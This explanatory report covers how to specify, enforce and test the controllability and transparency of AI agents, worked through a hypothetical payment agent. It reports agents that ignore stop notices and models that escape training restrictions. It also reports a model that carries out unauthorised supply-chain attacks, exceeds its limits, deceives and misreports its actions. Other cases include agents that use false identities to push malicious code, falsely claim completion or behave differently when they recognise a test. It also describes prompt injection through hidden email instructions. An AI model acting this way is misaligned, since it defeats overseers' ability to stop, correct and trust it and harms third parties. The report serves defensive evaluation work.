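People also need to test the checker itself. Random inspection often misses rare failures. If one in 1,000 approved actions is dangerous, a reviewer who inspects 300 has only about a 26% chance of seeing at least one. Testing the checker on 300 planted dangerous actions provides much more evidence for the same effort, since a checker that misses 11% of them would miss about 33. However, planted dangers may be easier to spot than real ones. Outsiders can look for weaknesses that the designers overlooked. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's checker with artificial cases, and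 after Anthropic strengthened it, the miss rate on those cases fell from 12% to 7%.

No matter how many AI checkers a system has, it still needs a check that does not depend on a model's judgment, such as a cap on the bank credential. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. In its experiment, people did badly when the dangerous request looked like another routine prompt, which is a reason to keep such reviews rare and give the reviewer enough time and information.

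### Blame without control

Suppose a clerk who has to check 30 requests an hour approves a forged invoice, and the log shows her name beside the payment. The firm can blame her for an error she had little chance of catching. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that human oversight does not reliably prevent the harms of these algorithms, so policies that require it create a false sense of security and let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and escape responsibility for the results. Green was not writing about today's agents, but his objection also applies to them wherever a company can point to a nominal overseer. The objection matters more now that laws such as the EU AI Act require human oversight of high-risk systems.

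Baum and colleagues reply by separating blame from the duty to explain. Whoever deploys an agent must explain what happened even if she is not at fault, but she deserves blame only if she cannot justify or excuse it. If the software failed to carry out reasonable rules, its provider must answer for that, and one party's responsibility does not reduce another's. This moves the main burden from the clerk to whoever set the limits and chose the system. But that person may also lack control, since Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an employer or regulator can dictate what she writes.

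Pan defends some checkpoints even if reviewers rarely intervene, because a bank may need them for audit or accountability. He adds that the bank should be able to explain which risk each checkpoint controls. Audit and accountability justify recording who approved a payment, but not treating the approval as proof of a careful check.

A company can also measure whether its overseers have real control. It could plant forged invoices among the clerk's requests and count how many she catches at her normal workload. If she misses most of them, the company has to give her more time, send her fewer requests or stop relying on her approval. Anthropic argues that rules should focus on whether people can effectively monitor agents and intervene, rather than require approval of every action. Anthropic benefits commercially from fewer interruptions, but Green's critique also gives reason to doubt that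 requiring someone to click "approve" protects anyone.

Green goes further, arguing that even a diligent overseer cannot make an inaccurate or unfair system fit for use. If the payment agent regularly mistakes forged invoices for real ones, the firm should repair or withdraw it before hiring more clerks. The finance director, not the clerk, should explain why the agent was still running, because the director chose it and decided how many requests the clerk must handle.

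## How can the requirements be made precise enough to check?

Suppose the finance director's policy for the payment agent says "A human can stop the agent." An inspector could not tell whether the firm complies, because the sentence is true whether any clerk can halt all payments in ten seconds, the only person with the password is on holiday until Monday, or the agent halts while its sub-agents keep working.

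Loring and Baptista (2026), in *The Difference Between an AI Control and a Description of One*, find the same fault in the common promise that a person will review an AI system's output. The two lawyers borrow a distinction from auditing. A stated control is what the policy promises, an operating control is the mechanism that carries out the promise, and the evidence is the record of what the mechanism did. The director has written only a stated control. Adding extensive records would not be enough to show that the control works, since a firm can thoroughly document a process that does not work.

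### Five parts of a checkable requirement

People can check a requirement if two inspectors with the same evidence would reach the same verdict. That takes five parts.

| Part | Question | Answer for stopping the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What brings the requirement into force? | Any of six named employees sends an authenticated stop command |
| Responder | Who or what must act? | The scaffold, on behalf of the agent and all its sub-agents |
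| Response | What must happen? | No new transfer reaches the bank until a named manager approves a restart |
| Limit | How quickly, and how often may it fail? | Within 30 seconds, every time |
| Evidence | Which record would prove a failure? | The bank's log, compared with the time of the command |

Loring and Baptista use a longer list of eight elements. It also includes the responder's information and practical authority, which matter most when the responder is a person. Other elements cover what the organisation does after a control fails and whether the failure changes anything afterwards.

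Aerospace engineers have a stricter version of this form. Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, in *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*, describe a NASA tool in which engineers write requirements in restricted English. Each sentence has up to six fields: scope, condition, component, the word "shall", timing and response. The tool translates the sentence into temporal logic, a mathematical language for statements about what happens when. In a simplified notation, the stop requirement becomes

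always (stop → within 30 seconds (halted until restart))

The arrow means "if … then", and "until" allows for a restart that never comes. Without the last two words, an agent that halted for one second and then carried on would pass. FRET also draws a timeline where engineers can change the inputs and see when the requirement fails, so they can catch such mistakes early.

If an engineer leaves out the timing, FRET assumes "eventually". The director's sentence is weak under that default, because an agent that must stop eventually could comply by stopping a year later, and no finite log could prove a violation.

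### The ten principles of the Singapore Consensus

Before writing requirements, a firm has to decide what they should cover. The Singapore Consensus is an international agreement on research priorities for AI safety, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report on managing the risks of agents, published in July 2026, names ten principles and divides the work on each.

| Principle | Agent's developer | Deployer | Others |
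|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Limits access to the current task and checks it before tool calls | Decides which actions need fresh permission | Cloud companies isolate the agent |
| Traceable identity | Builds the system that issues credentials | Manages credentials and withdraws old ones | Model developers announce major changes |
| Auditability | Builds the log | Protects the log and sets alerts | Whoever coordinates several agents keeps their logs consistent |
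| Validated deployment | Builds realistic tests | Sets conditions for release and for greater autonomy | Outside evaluators check the results |
| Adversarial resilience | Attacks the whole agent to find weaknesses | Tests its own tools and connections | Model developers attack the model on its own |
| Multi-agent stability | Sets rules for delegating work | Tests how the agents behave together | All parties plan for failures that spread |
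| Runtime assurance | Protects the agent's memory and saves versions to restore | Keeps sessions apart | A monitor independent of the agent looks for changes in its behaviour |
| Interruptibility | Builds stops that work outside the agent's reasoning | Decides when to use them | Whoever runs the agent's environment reverses its effects |
| Legibility | Builds explanations that people can follow | Chooses which decisions to flag | Companies agree on how agents explain their actions |
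| Human oversight | Builds ways for the agent to pause and ask | Chooses the mix of approval, monitoring and review | Whoever coordinates several agents keeps oversight consistent |

To make agents auditable, the companion report recommends logging an agent's tool calls and their results, the plans it rejected, and the retrieved information that influenced it. Users should also be able to see what the agent did on their behalf. Like all written reasoning, the record of rejected plans may not show what caused the agent's actions.

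Under the guidance on interruptibility, operators should be able to slow an agent down, pause it, cut it off from sensitive systems or end its run, depending on how serious the problem is. They should also be able to redirect it without abandoning the whole job.

For legibility, the companion report suggests combining a summary of the agent's plan, a trace of its tool calls and a note of whether it followed the rules at each stage. Deployers should flag important decisions as the agent makes them, because few users will search a log for them later.

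The companion report recommends that developers relax human approvals as an agent builds up a good record. This is sensible if the record covers the right cases. A thousand correct payments of €200 are little evidence of how the agent would handle a forged invoice for €15,000.

The companion report finds the strongest agreement on the design-stage principles of least privilege, traceable identity and auditability, though it does not rank the principles by maturity. Developers can draw on established security engineering for these, including tools that already work together. The report finds fewer settled practices for testing and deployment, and treats multi-agent systems and the supply chain of tools as open problems. Governments have asked for legibility for years, but the usual methods of explaining a single model output do not extend well to an agent's whole run.

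"Mature" here means that many organisations have adopted similar practices, which doesn't show that the practices prevent harm. The companion report describes its findings as exploratory and doesn't cover agents that work as engineered but pursue the wrong goal.

A principle still leaves most of the five parts unspecified. Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* matches common mechanisms to the principles they serve. For example, a kill switch serves safety. If a firm ticks "kill switch" on such a list, an inspector knows the mechanism but not who may use it or how fast it must work.

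### A specification for the payment agent

The payment agent works during office hours, pays small bills without approval and can send at most €4,000 a minute. Approved payments use a separate bank credential, and sub-agents never hold a bank credential. The figures below are illustrative.

| Requirement | Trigger | Responder | Response and limit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Payment limit | The agent submits a transfer without approval | The bank | Refuse any transfer that would take the day's unapproved total above €20,000 | The bank's record of refusals |
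| 2. Approval | A supplier's total for the day would pass €5,000, or its account number has changed in the past 30 days | The scaffold | Wait for a clerk, then send exactly what she approved, with no exceptions | Approvals matched to the bank's log |
| 3. Time to halt | One of six named employees sends a stop command | The scaffold | Let no new transfer reach the bank after 30 seconds | Time of the command compared with the bank's log |
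| 4. Sub-agents' credentials | A sub-agent finishes, or the payment agent stops | The server that issues credentials | Cancel all the sub-agent's credentials within 60 seconds | A trial request with each credential, which must fail |
| 5. Cancellation window | The bank accepts an unapproved transfer | The bank | Hold it for 4 hours, or 24 if the account is new, so that a clerk can cancel it | Times of acceptance and release |
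| 6. Complete log | Any agent calls a tool | The scaffold | Record the call and its result, missing no transfers and at most 1 in 10,000 other calls | Daily comparison with the logs of the bank and other services |
| 7. Reviewer workload | A clerk has received 15 approval requests in an hour | The scaffold | Send her no more that hour, and never treat silence as approval | Request times, and her refusal of at least 90% of planted forgeries |
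| 8. Ordinary performance | A valid invoice arrives, and nobody stops or redirects the agent | The agent | Pay at least 98% on time and at most 1 in 1,000 twice or to the wrong account | Monthly comparison of invoices with the bank's log |

The 30-second limit in requirement 3 is based on how much money the firm will accept losing while a stop takes effect. If it will accept €2,000, and the agent can send €4,000 a minute, the stop has to work within 30 seconds. The log's error limit involves a similar judgment. An agent that makes 30 tool calls a minute for eight hours makes 14,400, so the limit allows one or two missing log entries a day. That is tolerable for searches of a public register but not for transfers, which have a limit of zero.

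Requirement 8 is in the list of safeguards because an agent that never paid anyone would pass the other seven. Li and colleagues include ordinary usefulness in their definition of controllability for the same reason. Under their definition, an agent should yield when someone sends a control signal and work normally otherwise.

If the firm gives the agent more freedom, most of the numbers have to change.

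| | Clerk approves every payment | Agent pays small bills alone | Agent pays most bills alone, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most it can send in a day without approval | €0 | €20,000 | €200,000 |
| Time to halt | 10 minutes | 30 seconds | 5 seconds, with automatic halts at night |
| Time to cancel sub-agents' credentials | 1 hour | 60 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Usual cancellation window | None | 4 hours | Until noon on the next working day |
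| Missing log entries, apart from transfers | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Approval requests per clerk per hour | 20 | 15 | 5, each for a larger sum |
| Wrong payments proposed or made | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The most autonomous version can send €24,000 a minute, so it must halt within five seconds to stay within the same tolerable loss of €2,000. It also runs while staff are asleep, so a four-hour window that opens at 2 a.m. on Saturday would close before anyone looked. Only the daily spending limit is looser, and the tighter figures do not fully make up for it, because the firm could lose ten times as much in a day if every other control failed at once.

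### Software that checks each tool call

Instructions to the model would not reliably enforce these requirements. In the ControlBench tests by Li and colleagues, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 continued with a forbidden course of action in 63% of 900 tasks. Adding publicly available safety skills reduced this only to 58%.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, put the rules in separate software. Their system intercepts an agent just before it acts, after it receives a result and when it finishes. A rule names a triggering event, one or more conditions and a response. In the designers' own example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, and the software asks for confirmation unless Bob is a verified family member. The first half of requirement 2 might look like this in plain notation:

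```
RULE large_payment
WHEN the agent proposes a transfer
IF   today's payments to this supplier, including this one, exceed €5,000
THEN wait for a clerk to approve the transfer
```

When the model proposes a €3,000 transfer, the software adds up what the firm has already paid that supplier today. If that total is €2,500, the transfer would raise it to €5,500, so the software holds the transfer. Most of the work is in the "IF" line, because a programmer has to write a function that gets the total from a reliable source.

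An AgentSpec rule can also stop the agent, take a predefined action or prompt the model to reconsider. The last option depends on the model's judgment, a dependence the software was meant to remove, so it suits minor problems better than large payments.

Wang and colleagues tested their system, whose checks took milliseconds, on a coding agent given risky instructions. The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run, and human reviewers judged 58 of those 333 harmless. Most of the unflagged programs did not contain the flaw the instructions had asked for, so Wang and colleagues report that the system stops over 90% of unsafe runs. In tests with a household robot, the rules prevented every hazardous action but also cut the share of safe tasks completed from 58.6% to 54.3%.

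These are good results for a simple method, but the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested. A firm cannot write rules this way for a type of fraud nobody has thought of yet. Rules written by a language model, OpenAI's o1, were less complete, and for the robot they caught about 71% of the risky cases.

Enforcement can make an agent more useful as well as safer. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that small checks on tool calls raised both task completion and safety. The checks blocked actions that would have silently corrupted the data the agent needed to get right. A check that stops a payment agent from paying the same invoice twice could have the same benefit.

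### Harm from permitted steps

A fraudster who has taken over the payment agent could have it change a supplier's account number at 9:00 and send €4,900 to the new account at 9:05. The rule above allows both steps. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes how instructions hidden in an email can lead an agent to make such a series of ordinary calls. To catch such a series, software has to judge each call in light of earlier ones. Under the second half of requirement 2, the software does this by checking whether the account number has changed and whether a clerk has approved the payment.

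Several newer policy languages can express conditions of this kind. *VIGIL* (2026) keeps the familiar form of an access rule but applies it to the agent's whole run. In *Sapien* (2026), the rule-writer instead lists the permitted sequences, such as reading an invoice, matching it to an order, checking the account and paying. A call goes through only if it could be the next step in one of them. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) extends enforcement to several agents and can trace information back through any number of steps. A rule could therefore block a payment if the account number came from a web page that a sub-agent had read.

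Such rules need a history that the agent cannot invent. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks calls against a journal of earlier events and a snapshot of the business's own records. It does not accept text returned by a tool as evidence, so an invoice containing the words "already approved by finance" would not count as proof of approval.

There is less evidence about how well the newer languages work. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that AgentSpec appeared at a peer-reviewed conference and gives less weight to the reported results of some other systems, including VIGIL, because of their publication status.

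Even a rule that checks an agent's full history covers only the patterns somebody has described. An agent that sends €4,900 to one fraudulent supplier on each of 20 working days sends €98,000 without reaching the approval threshold. The firm could add a monthly limit of €15,000 for each supplier, but a fraudster could then spread the same total across seven suppliers. The daily cap limits the damage whatever the pattern, but someone still has to compare the payments with real deliveries.

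### Joining requirements to evidence

The firm has eight requirements and many records, but the finance director wants to know whether the agent is safe enough to use. A safety case is a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. It breaks that claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

The director's main claim might be that a hijacked agent can cost the firm at most €20,000 in unapproved payments before someone stops it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) would class this as a claim that depends on constraints, because it is true only while certain limits stay in place.

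| Smaller claim | Requirement | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can send only €20,000 a day without approval | 1 | The bank refuses trial transfers above the limit | Someone raises the limit |
| An accountant finds fraudulent payments the next morning, before the agent starts work | 6 | The accountant finds planted forgeries | A forged invoice matches a genuine order |
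| The firm can then stop the agent and everything it started | 3 and 4 | Stop drills and failed trial requests | A sub-agent runs outside the scaffold |
| The agent has no other way to spend money | None | A list of its tools and credentials | Someone gives it a company credit card |

Writing out the argument shows that the main claim depends on the agent having no other way to spend money, but none of the eight requirements includes this condition. It also shows how the possible loss changes if an assumption fails. For example, if the accountant misses the fraud on the first morning and finds it on the second, the possible loss doubles to €40,000.

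Different pieces of evidence can miss the same problem, just as two AI checkers can. If the approval rule and the accountant both rely on the same list of suppliers, one forged entry may get past both. Evidence is also specific to its setting, and *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) does not carry it over from one deployment to another. Successful drills at a firm with a different bank would not show that this firm's bank enforces the cap.

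Safety cases come from industries in which a plant or aircraft changes slowly. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) notes that they assume a fairly stable system, stable evidence and changes that people manage. But an agent's provider may update the model overnight, and other AI tools may have selected or summarised the evidence. The paper still considers safety cases among the most important methods available, but says they should track the events that would invalidate them. For the firm, those events would include a new model version, a new tool or a wider permission, and the case should be reopened after any of them, before the agent resumes work.

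### When requirements conflict or stop working

In the most autonomous version of the agent, the bank holds payments until noon on the next working day. If 3% of invoices arrive on the day they are due, the agent can pay at most 97% on time, which is below the 98% set by requirement 8. No software could meet both requirements. Engineers call such a set unrealisable, and Giannakopoulou and colleagues were developing ways for FRET to detect the problem. The firm has to decide which requirement to relax. It could keep the hold and apply the 98% only to invoices that arrive at least two working days before they are due.

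Other conflicts appear only when the workload is high. If 40 invoices need approval in an hour and two clerks may each receive at most 15 requests in that time, ten invoices have to wait. Somebody will then suggest approving those ten automatically, so requirement 7 rules that out in advance.

A number can also stop measuring what the firm cares about once people or agents work towards it. An agent could raise its punctuality score by classing difficult invoices as invalid. A team that has to report halts within 30 seconds might start counting only when the scaffold acknowledges the command. Clerks may learn to recognise the planted forgeries. The firm can make this harder by having someone outside the team choose which invoices count as valid, and by varying the forgeries. It should never accept the agent's own word that it has finished. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026)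 documents 31 undisputed cases of false completion. It argues that the software around an agent should both block forbidden actions and keep evidence that others can check.

New tools cause a failure that is harder to notice. If the bank adds an instant-payment tool and the firm connects it, a rule that applies to "transfer" may not apply to "instant payment", and the agent could use the new tool without any check. *LEANGUARD* avoids this by denying every action that no permit covers. But a useful tool then does nothing until someone writes a permit for it, and a busy administrator may write one that allows everything. So the firm needs a ninth requirement, that the scaffold block any newly connected tool until a named person has written its limits and the finance director has reviewed the safety case.

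## How can controllability and transparency be tested?

The payment agent has to halt within 30 seconds of a stop command. To test this, the firm must stop it many times while it is busy and compare each command with the bank's log. Four tests of this kind cover most of what the firm needs to know about controlling and inspecting its agent. The pass conditions in the table are illustrative.

| Test | Procedure | What the testers measure | Pass condition |
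|---|---|---|---|
| Stop drill | Send stop commands at random points during ordinary jobs | Time to halt, activity that continues afterwards, time to recover | Every halt takes under 30 seconds, nothing keeps running, and a clerk can account for every payment within an hour |
| Forbidden action within reach | State a rule, then leave open a way to break it | Attempts to break the rule, and attempts that succeed | No attempt succeeds, and the agent makes one in fewer than 1 run in 100 |
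| Reconstruction | Give independent investigators only the log of a run | Correct answers, wrong answers, "cannot tell" and time taken | They trace every transfer and answer nine out of ten other questions correctly |
| Planted errors | Mix forged invoices into a clerk's normal work | Forgeries caught, and genuine invoices refused | She catches at least 90% of the forgeries and refuses at most 2% of the genuine invoices |

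In the stop drill, testers send stop commands at random times so that they can't choose easy moments, such as when the agent is waiting for a reply. But a random command will rarely land on a step that lasts half a second, so they should also time some commands for difficult moments, such as just after the agent submits a transfer. After each halt, they check whether the agent's credentials still work, look for scheduled transfers and restart the job to see whether it pays anyone twice. They should judge the agent by its slowest halt. If 99 halts take 2 seconds and one takes 10 minutes, the average is only about 8 seconds, even though the agent could still send money for 10 minutes in one of the tests.

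Some drills should start with an alert instead of a command, because people cause much of the delay. In September 2026, a research model that OpenAI was training got around the restrictions meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. A drill timed from the final command would have left out nearly all of that delay.

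To test for forbidden actions, the firm could use a copy of the system connected to a fake bank. The testers leave the password for the approval system in a folder that the agent can read, forbid the agent to approve its own payments, and give it an urgent €6,000 invoice when no clerk is available. If the scaffold blocks an attempt to approve the payment, the model has failed but the system has worked, so the testers need to record both results. They should include jobs that the agent cannot finish within the rules, since agents seem most likely to break rules when they are stuck. They also need jobs that the agent can easily finish within the rules, or they will overestimate how often it breaks them in ordinary work.

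The reconstruction test needs an answer key that doesn't come from the log, such as the fake bank's records and a full recording of the run. Testers can put a false tool result into some logs and delete an entry from others to see whether the investigators notice. They should score "cannot tell" separately from a wrong answer, because a confident mistake could lead the firm to repair the wrong part. If two investigators work separately and reach different conclusions, the log is probably ambiguous, even if one of them is right. The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack was an unplanned version of this test without an answer key.

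The planted forgeries should be rare, because a clerk who expects one in every five invoices to be fake will be more watchful than usual. But this makes the test slow, and a score based on only a few forgeries is imprecise. If she catches 27 out of 30 (90%), her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 98%.

An agent that does nothing would pass the stop drill and never take a forbidden action, so testers need to run the same jobs without intervening and count how many the agent completes. These runs also help show whether a stop command had any effect, since an agent that normally finishes a job in 20 seconds will have stopped within 30 even if it ignores the command.

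### What ControlBench measures

ControlBench, which Li and colleagues introduced in May 2026, resembles the test that makes a forbidden action available to the agent. They gave its 900 tasks, 150 in each of six categories, to GPT-5.2 running on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, and planted fake passwords and keys in the agent's workspace. As a safeguard, they then added either SafeSkills, which are publicly available safety instructions for OpenClaw agents, or AutoSkills, which selects instructions automatically and writes new ones after failures.

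| Share of tasks in which the agent failed | No added safeguard | SafeSkills | AutoSkills |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 900 tasks | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Gathering information about internal systems | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Setting up lasting unauthorised access | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

Neither safeguard helped much. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the five-point improvement with SafeSkills runs from just above zero to nearly ten points. The interval for AutoSkills includes zero, so its four-point improvement might be chance. The comparison was also slightly uneven because the agent without safeguards had 15 minutes per session and up to eight retries, while the others had 10 minutes and five retries. This may account for part of the difference.

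Li and colleagues interpret the score as a "failure-to-yield" rate, meaning how often an agent continues despite a control signal. The published examples fit that description poorly. In one, the agent receives a request, presented as a security audit, to add a login key that will give someone permanent remote access. The request is harmful from the start, and nobody sends a stop command partway through. An agent that complies has failed to refuse a disguised attack, which is a serious fault but different from ignoring a person's command to stop.

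The scoring has the same problem. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, read each run along with the attacker's goal and judged whether the agent's behaviour was substantively harmful. An agent that receives a valid stop command during a harmless job and finishes the job anyway has failed to yield, but a judge checking for harm could easily pass it. ControlBench is better evidence about whether agents stay within limits set beforehand, such as a ban on reading passwords. The judge scores what an agent does, so an agent that reads the passwords and then refuses to continue still fails.

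The reported results also leave out usefulness on ordinary tasks, even though Li and colleagues include it in their definition of controllability. All 900 tasks are high-risk, so an agent that refused every request would get a perfect score. A firm choosing between SafeSkills and AutoSkills would need to know how many legitimate tasks each one blocks.

### Stop requests in the middle of a job

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested whether agents stop when told to. Agents logged in to a server to check its disk space, memory and workload. After an agent's first or second command, the experimenter sent a notice telling it to issue no more commands and return control to its operator. The notice appeared either in the output of the agent's last command or as a message in the conversation. Other agents did the same job without a notice.

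None of the 40 agents that received the notice stopped. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was roughly the rest of the job. All 20 agents that saw the notice in the conversation mentioned it, often after finishing, but none of the 20 that received it in command output mentioned it. Both models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, are old, and the result did not hold for every model of that period. When Munirathinam repeated the test with the notice in command output, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs. It finished all 10 jobs that nobody interrupted, so the notice almost certainly caused the stops.

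It isn't clear that an agent should obey a stop notice it finds in command output, since an attacker could have put it there. Ignoring a stop notice in the conversation is harder to defend. Newer models do better when conditions are clearer, as they did in tests by Biyani and colleagues where operators could sign their requests.

Munirathinam's experiments also show how easily a scoring method can go wrong. An early version searched each agent's final message for words such as "recuse", but the test account was called "recuse-demo", so the word could appear in any list of running programs. The mistake became apparent when the scorer marked an agent as having acknowledged a notice in a run that contained none. In a related test, Claude Code ran one command, saw a notice banning AI agents in the output, and declined to continue. A scorer that counted commands would have marked it as disobedient.

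Users may interrupt an agent to change its task as well as to stop it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) introduces InterruptBench, which tests six models on long web-browsing tasks in which the user adds, revises or withdraws a request. For the payment agent, these changes might be "pay the electricity bill too", "use the supplier's new account" and "don't pay the florist after all". The agent's earlier clicks have lasting effects, so it may have to undo work as well as change its plan. Munirathinam reports that the benchmark's designers found such interruptions still hard for strong models. A firm needs this test as well as the stop drill, because an agent that passes the drill may still handle a correction badly.

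### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose the payment agent halts correctly in all 300 drills. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p* and the drills are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 4.9% when *p* is 1%. Testers can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. Here, 95% confidence means that the method gives a bound that is too low in at most about 5% of cases.

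If an agent completes *n* test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate *p* is the solution to (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. This is approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Testers need about 3,000 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, and more if any run fails.

| Failures seen | Runs needed for a bound of 1% | Runs needed for a bound of 0.1% |
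|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 300 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 475 | About 4,750 |
| 2 | About 630 | About 6,300 |

The testers have to choose the number of runs in advance. If they keep going until they get 300 clean runs in a row and ignore the earlier failures, the bound no longer holds. If they repair the agent after a failure, they can start a new count, but the test should still include the case that failed.

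Small experiments leave a lot of uncertainty about how often a model behaves in a given way. Munirathinam found that GPT-4o mini stopped in none of 20 runs and calculated that its true rate of stopping could be as high as 17%. This upper limit is slightly higher than the rule of three gives because the method allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end of the range instead of 5% at one end.

Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on how often the event occurs. If the firm stops its agent ten times a year, one stop will fail every ten years on average. If the agent makes 1,000 payments a month, it will get ten of them wrong each month.

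Repeated runs of the same job are also less informative than runs of different jobs. In the tests by Biyani and colleagues, each collection gave a model 3,000 stop requests but contained only 50 jobs. In one collection, several models stopped every time. If all 3,000 tests were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.1%. If an agent always responded the same way within a job, there would be only 50 independent results, and the bound would be about 6%. The correct bound is probably between the two.

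Repeating a job is still useful for measuring consistency. Zhu and Cai cite τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, which showed that an agent can be much less likely to complete a task on every attempt than on a single one. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

### When the next run differs from the last 300

The bound applies only to jobs like the ones in the test, and a fraudster does not send a random sample of invoices. If he can try 1,000 versions of a forgery and keep the one that works, the agent's average performance on ordinary forgeries offers little protection. Testers can partly make up for this by hiring people, or using other agents, to look for the worst case, but the rule of three does not bound the risk from attacks they failed to think of.

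The agent can change too. If it keeps notes between jobs, its 300th run depends on what it wrote during the first 299. Any change that reopens the safety case, such as a model update, should also restart the count of test runs, because results from the old system are weak evidence about the new one. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) also treats gradual changes in an agent's behaviour during use as an unsolved compliance problem.

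Some models adapt to being tested. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) describes AI behaviour that undermines control as a major practical problem for safety testing. One of its examples is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model with this ability might hide dangerous skills or pretend to share its developer's aims.

Suppose an agent recognises 95% of tests and always behaves well in them, but breaks a rule in 5% of the runs it believes are real. Its failure rate in tests is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, and it has a 47% chance of passing 300 tests without a failure. If it does, the testers would report a failure rate below 1%, although the agent fails one time in 20 in real use. Running 3,000 tests would almost certainly reveal some failures but would still underestimate the real rate by a factor of 20.

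Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. It may be more likely to attack targets it has identified as fake. Testers can reduce both effects by replaying real jobs, giving the fake bank realistic delays and error messages, and comparing the agent's behaviour in tests with its behaviour at work. They cannot be sure they have removed every clue that the agent is being tested.

### Testing the model or the whole system

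Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested it on simulated cybersecurity jobs without OpenAI's standard safeguards. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which had a smaller set of tests. Such an attack slips malicious code into software that other people rely on. In some tests, Astra kept attacking after AISI had told it that anything not on a list was out of bounds. It sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its limits but went ahead because the action seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

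AISI acknowledged that awareness of the simulation may have influenced some of this behaviour, but still counted the actions as failures to follow instructions. The results are good evidence that Astra is more inclined than its predecessor to exceed its authority. They don't show how often a customer's agent would do so, because the customer's version has safeguards and usually does a very different job.

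Munirathinam's last experiment shows that testing a model alone can give very different results from testing the whole system. Six models received stop notices in a simulated job and stopped on their own in 28 of 120 runs (23%). When software around the model checked for the notice and ended the run, all 120 runs stopped. Munirathinam points out that this success rate follows from the design, so the experiment mainly checks that the software works with real models. The software did not stop any of the 60 runs without a notice. It would not stop an agent running somewhere else.

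A firm should test the whole system it intends to use, with the same tools, permissions, approval rules and staff. It should also test the model with some safeguards removed to see how much the system relies on them. If the model often tries to approve its own payments and the scaffold blocks every attempt, the system passes the test but has only one layer of protection.

While its training was paused in September, OpenAI tested its own system by having teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents found flaws that the company had not known about, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws in its own defences before resuming training on 1 October. Such adversarial tests can reveal weaknesses, but they cannot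 prove that none remain, even if every escape attempt fails.

### The danger of testing on the live internet

Simulations leave out much of what makes an agent's work difficult. Zhu and Cai find that researchers often evaluate recovery and verification only in environments they can reset, whereas a deployed agent may face irreversible effects. Connecting test agents to real services is one way to close that gap.

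AISI's live-internet runs in July 2026 show the risks of this. According to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*, which relays a report by Live Science, agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models took real actions without the researchers' permission in 10 of 122 cybersecurity runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented false identities, tried to get malicious code into open-source software and urged its maintainer, who had not agreed to be part of an experiment, to accept the changes.

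The rate was about 8%, and if the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be roughly 4% to 15%. Neither is an estimate of how often agents exceed their authority in general. AISI found that the setup had made some tasks difficult or impossible, and some agents looked for other routes when they got stuck. The runs are therefore less representative of ordinary work, but more useful for finding out what agents do under pressure. The 8% is also not directly comparable with Astra's 29.2%, which comes from simulated tests.

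Testers can avoid most of this danger by running the test with forbidden actions entirely on copies of outside services. If they need a live service for another test, they can use their own accounts, allow connections only to named sites, cap spending at a few euros and have someone who can cut the connection watch the test. They should also check beforehand that the job is possible and give the agent an acceptable way to report that it cannot finish. The payment firm could try its stop drill at the real bank with €1 transfers between two of its own accounts.

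### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI's own tests led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back and was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. The model was therefore less controllable and less transparent than its predecessor.

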